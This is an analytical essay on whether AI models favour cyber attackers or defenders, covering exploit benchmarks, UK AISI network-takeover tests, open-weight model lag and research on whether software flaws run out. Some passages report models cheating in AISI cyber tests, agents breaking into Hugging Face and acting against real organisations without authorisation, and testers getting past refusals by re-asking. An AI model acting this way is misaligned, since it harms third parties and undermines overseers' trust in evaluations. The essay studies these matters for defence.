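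The fourth effect is on how long an attacker can wait before using a secret zero-day. If defenders' models are likely to find the flaw soon, the attacker has a reason to use it now, perhaps early in an international crisis. But if the same models make new zero-days easy to find, losing one matters less and the attacker has less reason to hurry. Whether attackers act sooner or later depends on how many flaws are left.

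Some of the harm might not involve an attack. Lohn points out that defenders can always withdraw a service they can't protect, and better attackers could force them to withdraw useful ones. A count of successful break-ins would not include that loss.

The list is more useful for checking a simple forecast than for making a new one. Lohn calls the judgements preliminary and doesn't weigh them against each other, so 30 small effects could matter less than one large one. Lohn also treats AI that works reliably on its own, and AI with expert skill, as stages still to come. Models have now at least partly reached both stages in finding flaws and writing exploits, so some of the effects Lohn linked to them may already be arriving.

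### Forecasts with conditions attached

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to end up with the advantage after a difficult period. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) are less sure. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, they expect attackers to gain more in the short term, and think the balance "could eventually" move towards defenders if there is a coordinated effort to test models, build AI into defences and design safer software.

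They reached this view by dividing attack and defence into steps and grading AI's effect on each, from no demonstrated effect to large-scale use in the real world. AI was already helping defenders test software and detect intrusions. It was helping much less with triage and repair, and they found no research specifically on using AI to install fixes. This is a problem for defenders because both sides benefit when AI speeds up the search for flaws, but only defenders have to repair the software and install the fixes.

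Parts of the assessment are out of date. Guo and colleagues found that AI attacks on software existed mostly in research settings, and that the best models rarely solved expert-level hacking problems. Neither finding holds after Mythos Preview's exploits and the Hugging Face break-in. Repair has also advanced, and developers now sell tools that write patches. The paper recommended giving defenders early access to new models, which is roughly what Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, but Guo and colleagues proposed this as one part of a much larger effort.

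In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, October 2025), Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron warn that AI could tip the balance completely towards attackers, in what they call a "singularity event". They then imagine how defence might catch up in four overlapping phases. Researchers use AI to find flaws faster. Organisations turn that research into a routine operation, which the essay calls VulnOps. Software companies build this work into development, so that they continuously find and repair flaws before release. Finally, organisations use AI to repair the software they run, including products bought from others.

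The final phase would make the biggest difference to a trailing-edge organisation. In the Fernzip example, the hospital waited 40 days after the public patch for its imaging supplier to send an update. A hospital with a "self-healing network" could have repaired the imaging system without waiting for the supplier. But the three authors ask who would be liable if the hospital's own patch broke the machine, and whether the supplier would still support it. They call the whole sequence speculation and don't estimate how long defenders would need to complete it.

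*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), likewise makes its thesis depend on "sufficient coordination and action". A forecast that defenders will win if everyone cooperates allows for years of damage if they don't, so it is hard to prove wrong unless it specifies how much cooperation is enough.

### The case that the alarm is overstated

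Sceptics can accept everything that Anthropic reports about Mythos Preview and still doubt that it changes much. Criminals rarely need a new exploit when they can use a stolen password, trick an employee or attack a known flaw that nobody has patched, so a tool that finds thousands of new flaws would make little difference to them. Murphy and Stone, who are not sceptics, agree that attacks on trailing-edge organisations frequently succeed through human failures of this kind. Withers also observed in 2025 that simple attacks were still working.

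The number of flaws found can also overstate the danger. According to Mosk's figures, before Project Glasswing attackers exploited only about one in seventy of the participating firms' disclosed flaws within a month. Attackers won't necessarily exploit thousands more flaws because thousands more are found. Lohn adds that much of hacking was already automatic. Worms have spread without human help for decades, and AI can't do much to speed up copying a file. Experts have overestimated cyberattacks before, as many did when Russia invaded Ukraine.

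Cybersecurity firms also do better when their customers are frightened. Murphy and Stone cite a projection that organisations would spend $213 billion on cybersecurity in 2025. Several of the firms that receive this money, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, were launch partners in Project Glasswing. AI developers gain as well, since a model that sounds too dangerous to release also sounds very capable. Estimates of the harm vary so widely that they could support almost any sales pitch. In a Lawfare interview with Withers, the host put the cost of cybercrime in 2025 at between $1.5 trillion and $10 trillion.

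The companies' financial interest is a reason to check their claims, and outsiders have checked some of them. Maintainers patched the flaws that Anthropic named, and a government institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated network. These checks support the companies' claims about what the model can do, but they don't support any particular forecast of the damage. The charge of exaggeration is strongest against those forecasts.

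The argument about ordinary methods is weaker than it looks, because AI makes those methods easier too. Guo and colleagues found that AI-assisted attacks on people had already reached a large scale in 2025, when the use of AI against software was still mostly experimental. In one case in Hong Kong, criminals used a faked video call from a company's finance chief to steal $25 million. Some figures deserve caution. A reported 135% rise in such deception after ChatGPT became popular, for example, doesn't show that ChatGPT caused it. But known flaws are clearly easier to exploit now that models can write the exploits. If most attackers were short of labour rather than flaws, defenders should worry about AI supplying that labour.

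The sceptics have a stronger case about where to spend money. Perfect software would not stop someone from logging in with a stolen password. In the UK survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 40% of businesses used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. Many of the rest may gain more from turning it on than from searching for zero-days.

### Where the views part

All sides accept that AI helps both attackers and defenders. Their forecasts differ because they answer five questions differently, and evidence could settle most of them.

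- How long is the defenders' head start? According to CSIS, most assessments say that China either already has models with comparable cyber abilities or will have them in slightly less than a year. The value of a head start also depends on something that Withers and Lohn both ask: do stronger models find everything that weaker ones find? If an attacker's older model finds 1,000 flaws and the defenders have already fixed 99.9% of them, one is left, and one may be enough. If the stronger model catches them all, none is left.

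- How many exploitable flaws are there? Withers thinks that complex software contains an effectively inexhaustible supply, at least as developers write it today. In that case more searching always gives attackers something new. If the supply is limited and developers add few new flaws, defenders can eventually find most of them.

- Can developers repair flaws as fast as AI finds them? *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which the attackers already working on an unpatched flaw attract others, so a long delay can become much more dangerous than a short one. Finding flaws and patching them are separate bottlenecks in this model, and defenders who speed up only one can still fall behind.

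- How quickly do fixes reach the machines that need them? Murphy and Stone's argument depends on this more than on anything that happens at Google or Anthropic. Equifax had the patch and had told its staff to install it.

- Who coordinates the work, and who pays for it? Guo and colleagues make the defenders' eventual advantage depend on a joint effort, but no single group controls all the steps. Murphy and Stone want governments to subsidise security checks for small organisations and to let people sue companies that lose their data through negligence. Without some such pressure, an organisation can save money on security and leave its customers or patients to bear much of the cost of an attack.

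## How long the defenders' head start lasts

In 2026 the best-placed defenders had about seven months with a powerful hacking model before anyone could download one of similar ability. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners in April. In November the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos Preview's successor in tests by the UK government. Organisations outside Anthropic's programme had less time, if any. How long the next head start lasts depends on how fast the best models improve and how closely the others follow.

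### Writing exploits for known flaws

Anthropic's Firefox test, in which Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits and Opus 4.6 wrote two, covered one stage of an attack. The imitation browser they attacked had no sandbox to keep a hijacked page away from the rest of the computer. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview separately combined four browser flaws into an attack that also got past the sandbox, but one success doesn't show how often it could do that.

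Anthropic designed the Firefox test, so benchmarks from university researchers are stronger evidence. ExploitBench, led from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The model receives the vulnerable version and the patch, and earns credit for up to 16 abilities, from triggering the flaw to running arbitrary code inside the engine, with V8's internal sandbox switched on. Cheng and colleagues ran the Claude models themselves and sent the results to the benchmark's creators for checking. Mythos Preview reached the top level for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached it under the same conditions, though one did so twice with custom software around it.

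ExploitGym is broader, with 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other open-source programs. Each model had two hours per flaw, with some standard defences switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15. The ExploitGym paper estimates that only 60 to 70% of the flaws can lead to a full exploit, so Mythos Preview succeeded on roughly a quarter of those.

Both benchmarks give the model a known flaw, which puts it in roughly the position of a criminal who has just read a patch. They don't test whether the model could have found the flaw on its own.

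Tests that use old flaws are also less reliable, because a model's training data may describe those flaws. Carlini and colleagues noticed Mythos Preview referring to published instructions when they gave it a few known Linux flaws. Anthropic's test on smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, avoids this problem by using 12 attacks that became public only after the models' training data ended. The model has to find each flaw as well as exploit it. With eight tries at each, Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about 75% more than the next best model.

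### Taking over a simulated network

A real attack on a company takes many steps across many machines. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out such an attack with The Last Ones, a 32-step simulation with about 20 machines that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. In July AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran the same simulation on Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

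| Model | Can anyone download it? | Full takeovers in 10 attempts | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | No | 0 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026), first version tested | No | 3 | 22 |
| Best US models by July 2026 | No | 6 or 7 | 28.5 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Yes | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Yes | 1 | 17 |

The simulation is easier than a real attack because the model starts inside the network and AISI planted a route for it to find. Nobody is defending the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. In April AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

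Within weeks AISI had a newer version of Mythos Preview, which took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation centred on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. A model's hacking ability can therefore improve a lot between product launches.

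AISI has since built harder networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models in its title had broken in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded all 12 times. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

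This removes two objections to the April result, the weak security and the planted route. But there was still no security team watching, and Thesis9 adds that a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra an early advantage. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that the public versions have, so a criminal with an ordinary account should not expect the same results. Someone with a downloaded model of equal ability could.

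Test scores can overstate or understate a model's hacking ability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models broke the rules of AISI's cyber tests in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, for example by taking prohibited shortcuts. Cheating that testers miss inflates a model's score. Scores can also be too low because AISI limits how much computing each attempt can use. In The Last Ones, the models were still making progress when they reached the limit, and an attacker with more money could let them continue.

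### A jump or the usual pace

Rivals might have needed a long time to match Mythos Preview if it was a one-off leap, but they would have matched it soon if it was only slightly early.

AISI tracks models' progress by estimating how long a human expert would need for each task in a large set, then working out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length models could handle at that success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate in November 2025 had been eight months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI couldn't say by how much, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

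The research organisation Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into a single index that mostly measures the ability to write exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Mythos Preview was therefore a real jump, but the old trend would have reached the same level around November 2026.

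Epoch AI also explains why some people thought the two models were equal. Testers had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, and many older tests were too easy to show a difference between the stronger version and its rivals.

There is much weaker evidence of a jump in the ability to find flaws. Epoch AI found that the number of high- and critical-severity flaws recorded across 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million of credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence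 that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools.

Attackers may therefore have had good flaw-finding models before April 2026. The main advantage exclusive to Mythos Preview's first users was the ability to turn flaws into exploits. This also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and helps them decide which flaws to fix first.

### How far behind the free models are

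In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) repeated the forecast on 2 June, which made 2 December the earliest date. It predicted that many other AI companies would have such models and might release them without safeguards against misuse. Anthropic had a reason to stress the urgency, since it was announcing an expansion of its own programme to about 150 more organisations.

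OpenAI was close behind. Its GPT-5.5 also came out in April and became the second model to complete The Last Ones. In May, OpenAI offered security professionals a limited preview of a specialised version, GPT-5.5 Cyber, as ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reported. By July, four closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, had completed the simulation.

AISI measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by matching each open-weight model to a closed model of similar ability and counting the months between their releases. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, matched February's Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only the previous November's Opus 4.5 on simulated networks.

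As AISI warned, none of this showed that open-weight models could repeat the jump Mythos Preview had made. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench in July, and the results gave some reason to doubt that they could. Kimi K3 wrote no complete exploits for the 41 flaws, while the best models averaged 20.

Moonshot closed much of that distance within months. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the newer Kimi model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with better security, though neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June as a modest improvement on Mythos Preview. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's parameters about five months later, in November, and AISI judges that the lag has stayed roughly the same.

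Anthropic's forecast was therefore about right, though the first open-weight model arrived slightly sooner than predicted. It is less clear whether "many" companies had such models by December. OpenAI and Moonshot did, and DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, probably did too, judging by Moonshot's own tests.

With a similar lag, more powerful models would soon be available to anyone. AISI was already publishing tests of GPT-6 Astra in late September. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one that can break into Zero Energy should appear between about January and April 2027.

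Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model, and its built-in refusals may do little. In AISI's July tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers responded by asking again a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack networks.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to limit the danger of K3.1 Pro by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training data, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The company then compared the released model with a version trained with that material included, using its own test of how well a model exploits real flaws.

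| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The developer deliberately cut the model's hacking ability, which doubled the share of tasks it failed from 9.5% to 19%. But the released version was still far better at hacking than K3, the model it replaced, and kept more than four fifths of the improvement.

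One likely reason is that hacking ability comes largely from general programming skill, as it does in Mythos Preview. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding benchmark. To remove much more of its hacking ability, Moonshot would have had to make it a worse programmer. The cuts also came late in training. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with a lot of further training, so it presumably kept what K3 had already learned about attacks.

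Someone who downloads the model can also train it further on the missing material. Nobody has published a test of this on K3.1 Pro, but in October AISI studied a similar method in open-weight biology models. It found that removing dangerous data worked well at first, but that further training might undo the effect.

Moonshot's restraint also has little effect if attackers can use another model. According to Moonshot's own figures, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash was already slightly better at writing exploits than the released version of K3.1 Pro. Holding back hacking ability gives defenders extra time only if every developer of comparable open-weight models does it.

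### Attackers known to have used AI

There is much less public evidence about how criminals and states use these models than about what the models can do. Reports also tend to mix attacks that AI carried out with attacks that people only suspect it helped with.

The clearest deliberate case is from autumn 2025, when Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that AI had conducted almost entirely by itself. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls it the first such large-scale campaign. It came months before Mythos Preview, so attackers could hand most of the work to AI without the newest models. Booz Allen also mentions reports that suspected Chinese attackers used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. The attackers' identity and AI's role are less certain in that case. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, uses these cases to argue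 for more American investment in AI for attack and defence.

Other AI-run attacks involved no criminals. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and agents in a routine AISI cyber test took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. These accidents are good evidence that models can act against real systems, but they don't show how many criminals are using models.

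Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout said in ITPro that AI tools are now "a standard part of the attacker toolkit", but a claim this general could be true even if most criminals use AI only to write emails. The victim of a break-in can often see what an intruder did, but rarely which tool wrote the exploit. A very fast attack on a newly patched flaw might come from AI or from a skilled team that read the patch quickly, so a rise in such attacks doesn't prove that AI caused it.

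The developer of a closed model can sometimes determine whether an AI ran an attack, because its own records show what users asked the model to do. When attackers run a downloaded model on their own machines, only the attackers have such records. As open-weight models improve, AI-run attacks could become more common while confirmed cases become rarer.

This also weakens an argument Epoch AI reports from sceptics, who pointed out that GPT-5.5's launch caused no cyber catastrophe. GPT-5.5 was a closed model with safeguards. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better test of whether such abilities lead to a wave of attacks because attackers can download it, but they have been able to do so only since November.

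### What would lengthen or shorten the head start

Money can partly make up for a weaker model. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated network cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. Repeated attempts help when success depends partly on luck, but not when the model gets stuck at the same step every time. V4-Pro also didn't get as far as the other two models. Better software around a model can help too, as the two extra ExploitBench successes showed. The lag for a well-funded attacker may therefore be shorter than AISI's figure.

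Followers can also catch up by copying. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, which is usually cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so badly at exploits. A model trained on another's answers would learn little about hacking if the stronger model refused to help with it. If so, good safeguards on closed models might slow the spread of hacking skill both by blocking criminals and by giving rival developers less to copy. K3.1 Pro's rapid improvement suggests that the second effect doesn't last long.

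Access to computer chips also affects how long the head start lasts. Constantin reports that in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. Stricter enforcement of export controls might slow Chinese developers, who make several of the strongest open-weight models, but it wouldn't affect models that are already public.

If the length of tasks that the best closed models can reliably do keeps doubling every 4.7 months, open-weight models that lag by four to seven months can reliably do tasks between about a third and just over half as long. If progress speeds up and the lag stays the same, defenders with the best models will have a larger advantage over attackers at any moment. But attackers will still get each new level of ability after the same delay, and the abilities they get will be more dangerous.

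Developers can lengthen the head start by giving defenders a model earlier or by waiting longer to publish its parameters. Earlier access depends on how widely developers are willing to share their strongest models, and later publication depends on every open-weight developer agreeing to wait. In the invented example of 1,000 flaws, a six-month head start, close to what defenders had in 2026, lowered the peak in attacks by only about a fifth.

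## Whether software can run out of exploitable flaws

A head start helps defenders only if they fix flaws that attackers would otherwise have used. In the invented example of 1,000 flaws, each fix was assumed to leave attackers with less to exploit. Researchers have disagreed since 2004 about whether this is true of real software.

### Rescorla's doubts about looking for flaws

Most people in security assume that finding a flaw and publishing it with a patch makes users safer. In 2004 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, worked out when this is true. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. Publishing it tells attackers too, and they break into machines whose owners are slow to update. If the researcher says nothing, no attacks follow unless an attacker finds the same flaw. In that case there are some secret attacks, and then the public ones once the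 flaw comes to light. Publishing therefore reduces the expected harm only if

*p* × (secret attacks + public attacks) > public attacks

where *p* is the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw.

In an invented example where publication leads to 100 break-ins and secret use would have added 20, publishing is worthwhile only if *p* is above 83%. If users updated faster and publication led to only 10 break-ins, the threshold would fall to 33%.

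Rescorla estimated *p* from how quickly people were using up the supply of flaws. If the supply is shrinking, new discoveries in an old program should become rarer. He found no clear decline in the rate of discovery for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. A constant rate would mean that the supply was effectively endless and *p* was close to zero. Even on assumptions that favoured the searchers, half the flaws would remain after about two and a half years. But each program had only 39 to 111 recorded flaws, so he could easily have missed a real decline.

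The paper also makes an exception for discovering flaws automatically, which Rescorla thought might well be worthwhile. Rescorla aimed the argument mainly at the routine publication of one more flaw of a familiar kind. The exception matters more now that AI models search automatically, but many of the flaws they find are of familiar kinds, so the question about *p* remains.

### OpenBSD's old flaws

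Rescorla's database often did not record that older versions of a program had a flaw, so old flaws looked new. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), avoided this by using OpenBSD's source history to find when each flaw entered the code. Of the flaws already present in May 1998, people reported 58 in the first half of the 7.5-year study and 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter estimated, using a statistical model fitted to the reports, that about two thirds of these old flaws had been found.

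Ozment and Schechter's study is better evidence than Rescorla's that searching uses up flaws, though it took at least 2.6 years to find half of the ones reported. Its main weakness is that they couldn't measure how hard people were looking, and reports also fall when searchers lose interest. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found that the number of people committing security fixes at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rose and fell with the number of fixes, so it's hard to tell whether fixes dropped because there were fewer flaws or fewer people working on them.

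OpenBSD is also unusual because its developers have long put security first. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 22 years, added nine years of Firefox, and found that both became less vulnerable. But XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* found no general rise or fall across a larger set of projects, although some changed a lot in one direction or the other.

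The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD was in the code for most of the period Ozment and Schechter studied. They extrapolated their estimate from the flaws people were finding with the tools of the time. Newer tools can find many more flaws in software that seemed nearly free of them.

### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Fixing a flaw protects users only if an attacker would otherwise have found it. If defenders fix 100 flaws in a program and attackers would have found five of them, the work has removed five opportunities for attack.

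When Rescorla's paper came out, a critic on a mailing list objected that, in his experience, different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that the question was open and understudied. The best early data came in 2017 from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study by Ablon and Bogart at the think tank RAND. They got access to a private collection of more than 200 zero-days and checked how many of these flaws others had since found and made public. According to CyberScoop, the share was 0.87% after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. Defense Daily reported that the average zero-day stayed secret for 6.9 years.

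On these figures, an attacker with 100 zero-days would lose about six of them in a year because others would find them too. Such a low rediscovery rate also gives governments a reason to keep the zero-days they find. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare enough, a US government review acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose a zero-day.

RAND's overlap looks very low compared with the decline in OpenBSD. One likely reason is that RAND's collection contained flaws that skilled people had chosen to build exploits for, while OpenBSD's reports included minor flaws. The flaws most useful to attackers may be among the last that defenders find. Ablon also warned that the results apply only to similar collections, and that the study compared private flaws with public ones. Two attackers could therefore have held the same secret flaw without RAND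 knowing.

All of RAND's data came from people searching for flaws between 2002 and 2016. The overlap between what different searchers find is probably higher now that many of them use the same few models, which would fit Anthropic's report that rediscovery is growing. A higher overlap makes fixing a flaw more valuable and leaving it unfixed more dangerous.

### Firefox in 2026

Firefox is the best available test of whether AI can find all of a program's flaws, because several models have searched it and Mozilla publishes a lot about the results. In February, Mozilla fixed 22 flaws that Opus 4.6 had found, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Mozilla then built its own search system, first around Opus 4.6 and later around Mythos Preview. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Mythos Preview found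 271 of the flaws fixed in Firefox 150, including 180 rated high severity. That is about twelve times what Opus 4.6 had found two releases earlier, but Mozilla had also greatly improved its search system in between. Mozilla's AI searches found one flaw that was 15 years old and another that was 20.

| Period or release | Security flaws fixed in Firefox |
|---|---|
| Average month in 2025 | 21.5 |
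| February and March 2026 | 60 to 70 a month |
| April 2026, all releases | 423 |
| Late September 2026, one release | 76 |
| Firefox 158, 13 October | 77 |
| Firefox 159, 27 October | 167 |

The 2025 average comes from Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). The three autumn counts come from Antipov's *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (2026), eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026) and Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026).

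Mozilla now releases a new version of Firefox every two weeks, so comparing single versions is misleading. The two October versions together fixed 244 flaws, well below April's total but about eleven times an average month in 2025. Mozilla has also changed how it counts flaws. In April it grouped 316 flaws found by its own staff under three CVE numbers. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that it now publishes a separate notice for each memory error its staff find, and they warn against judging security by CVE counts alone. This change could account for part of the jump between Firefox 158 and 159.

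OpenAI's tools also found dozens of the flaws fixed in Firefox 159, according to TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026). In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* reported OpenAI's claim that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox. So a newer model still found many flaws six months after the search with Mythos Preview.

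These later flaws were about as serious as the earlier ones. Mozilla gave a high severity rating to 66% of the 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found, and to 65% of all the flaws fixed in Firefox 159. The ratings measure potential harm, so it's unknown whether the later flaws were harder to find. GPT-6 Cyber may have found old flaws that Mythos Preview missed in code it had searched. But programmers could also have added some of the flaws since April, and others could be in files that nobody had searched. In May, Mozilla said that it was still searching selected parts of the code and hadn't found all the old flaws.

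Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, is more hopeful. In TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026), Holley says defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". His argument, quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, is that attackers benefit when people can find flaws that machines can't, because an attacker can spend months of expensive human work finding one. If machines can find everything that people can, this advantage disappears. This is a good argument about attackers who rely on people to find flaws, but an attacker with next year's model might find flaws that neither people nor this year's models can.

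The Firefox figures show that the browser had far more findable flaws than anyone's 2025 reports suggested. They don't yet show that those flaws are running out, but eight months is too short to conclude that they never will.

### Making flaws useless

Defenders can leave attackers without exploitable flaws even if they don't find every mistake. Firefox confines each website's code to a sandbox, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to take control inside the sandbox and at least one more to escape. If defenders eliminate the ways to escape, the flaws inside the sandbox become much less useful.

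Mozilla has some evidence that a design change can block a whole class of attacks. After researchers reported several sandbox escapes that relied on the same weakness in Firefox's design, Mozilla changed the design instead of fixing the escapes one at a time. When its staff later read the records of the AI searches, they saw that the models had repeatedly tried this route and failed. In a 2004 exchange with Rescorla, Ariel Waissbein of Core Security had argued that the real benefit of finding flaws comes when people learn from them how to conclusively solve a whole class of mistakes. If so, a flaw that no attacker would have found can still be worth studying.

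### Writing fewer new flaws

Even if the old flaws run out, programmers keep adding new ones. Checking code before release avoids Rescorla's objection. Nobody is running the code yet, so fixing a flaw causes no public attacks and is worthwhile even if attackers had only a small chance of finding it. Mozilla plans to have its AI system examine each change as programmers submit it. How well this works will depend on how many flaws the system misses, because an attacker can run a newer model on the same code a year later.

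In a memory-safe language such as Rust, a program that accesses memory it shouldn't either won't build or stops running, so Fernzip's missing check might have led to a crash instead of a takeover. Firefox would probably benefit a lot, since most of April's fixes were covered by grouped notices that Braun and Kerschbaumer describe as being for memory errors. OpenBSD would benefit less, since most of its security bugs had other causes, according to *Categorizing OpenBSD Bugs*, a small and admittedly rough analysis.

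Using a safe language only for new code also leaves the old code as it was. A study of OpenBSD found that at least 61% of its lines were unchanged after 7.5 years, and that 62% of the flaws reported during the study dated from before it began. AI could make rewriting cheaper, as Anthropic hopes, but a rewrite can introduce new mistakes.

Formal verification goes further, because a proof that the code meets its specification holds for every possible input. The code then has no flaws in anything the specification covers, including flaws that no model has searched for, and no amount of searching can establish that. But someone still has to write the right specification. A proof that Fernzip never touches memory outside its own wouldn't stop it from unpacking a file over the hospital's patient records, unless the specification also prohibited that. The proof also needs updating whenever the code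 changes, work that OpenAI hopes its models' mathematical ability will make easy.

AI-written code could cancel out these gains through volume alone. Ozment and Schechter's data shows an average of 6.6 reported flaws per million lines of code. At that rate, a company that went from writing one million new lines a year to ten million would go from about 7 new flaws a year to 66. However, across eight OpenBSD versions in their data, the link between more code and more flaws was weak enough that it could have been chance.

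The rate may not fall by itself, either. Shi and colleagues found that newer developers didn't necessarily write safer code than earlier ones, even as the software overall improved. Models could do better because a company can train them to avoid known mistakes. But they could also repeat one mistake in thousands of programs, each with a different owner who has to find and fix it.

### Weaknesses outside the code

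Scanning source code won't reveal that a hospital left a database open to the internet or never changed a default password. In the 2004 mailing-list discussion of Rescorla's paper, a practitioner posting from notatla.org.uk described fixing many easy-to-find configuration flaws like these and was "not about to run out" of them.

Configuration flaws don't run out the way flaws in shared code might, because closing off one hospital's database doesn't secure another's. Staff also create new flaws when they install machines or open accounts. AI agents can help if the owner gives them access to the live system, as Brockman did with his website. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, multi-factor authentication and thorough logging, partly because these protect an organisation even when a patch arrives late.

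### What would settle the question

The most useful test would be to have two very different models search the same old version of a program. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. If the models find *A* and *B* flaws and have *C* of them in common, the total that such models can find is roughly

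*N* = *A* × *B* / *C*

If one model finds 200 flaws and the other finds 100, the estimated total is 400 if they have 50 in common, and 4,000 if they have only 5. Models that search in similar ways would overlap more, which would make the estimate too low. The test has to use a version of the software from before the flaws were fixed, so that the second model can still find them. For example, OpenAI could run GPT-6 Cyber on Firefox 149 and count how many of the 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found it also finds.

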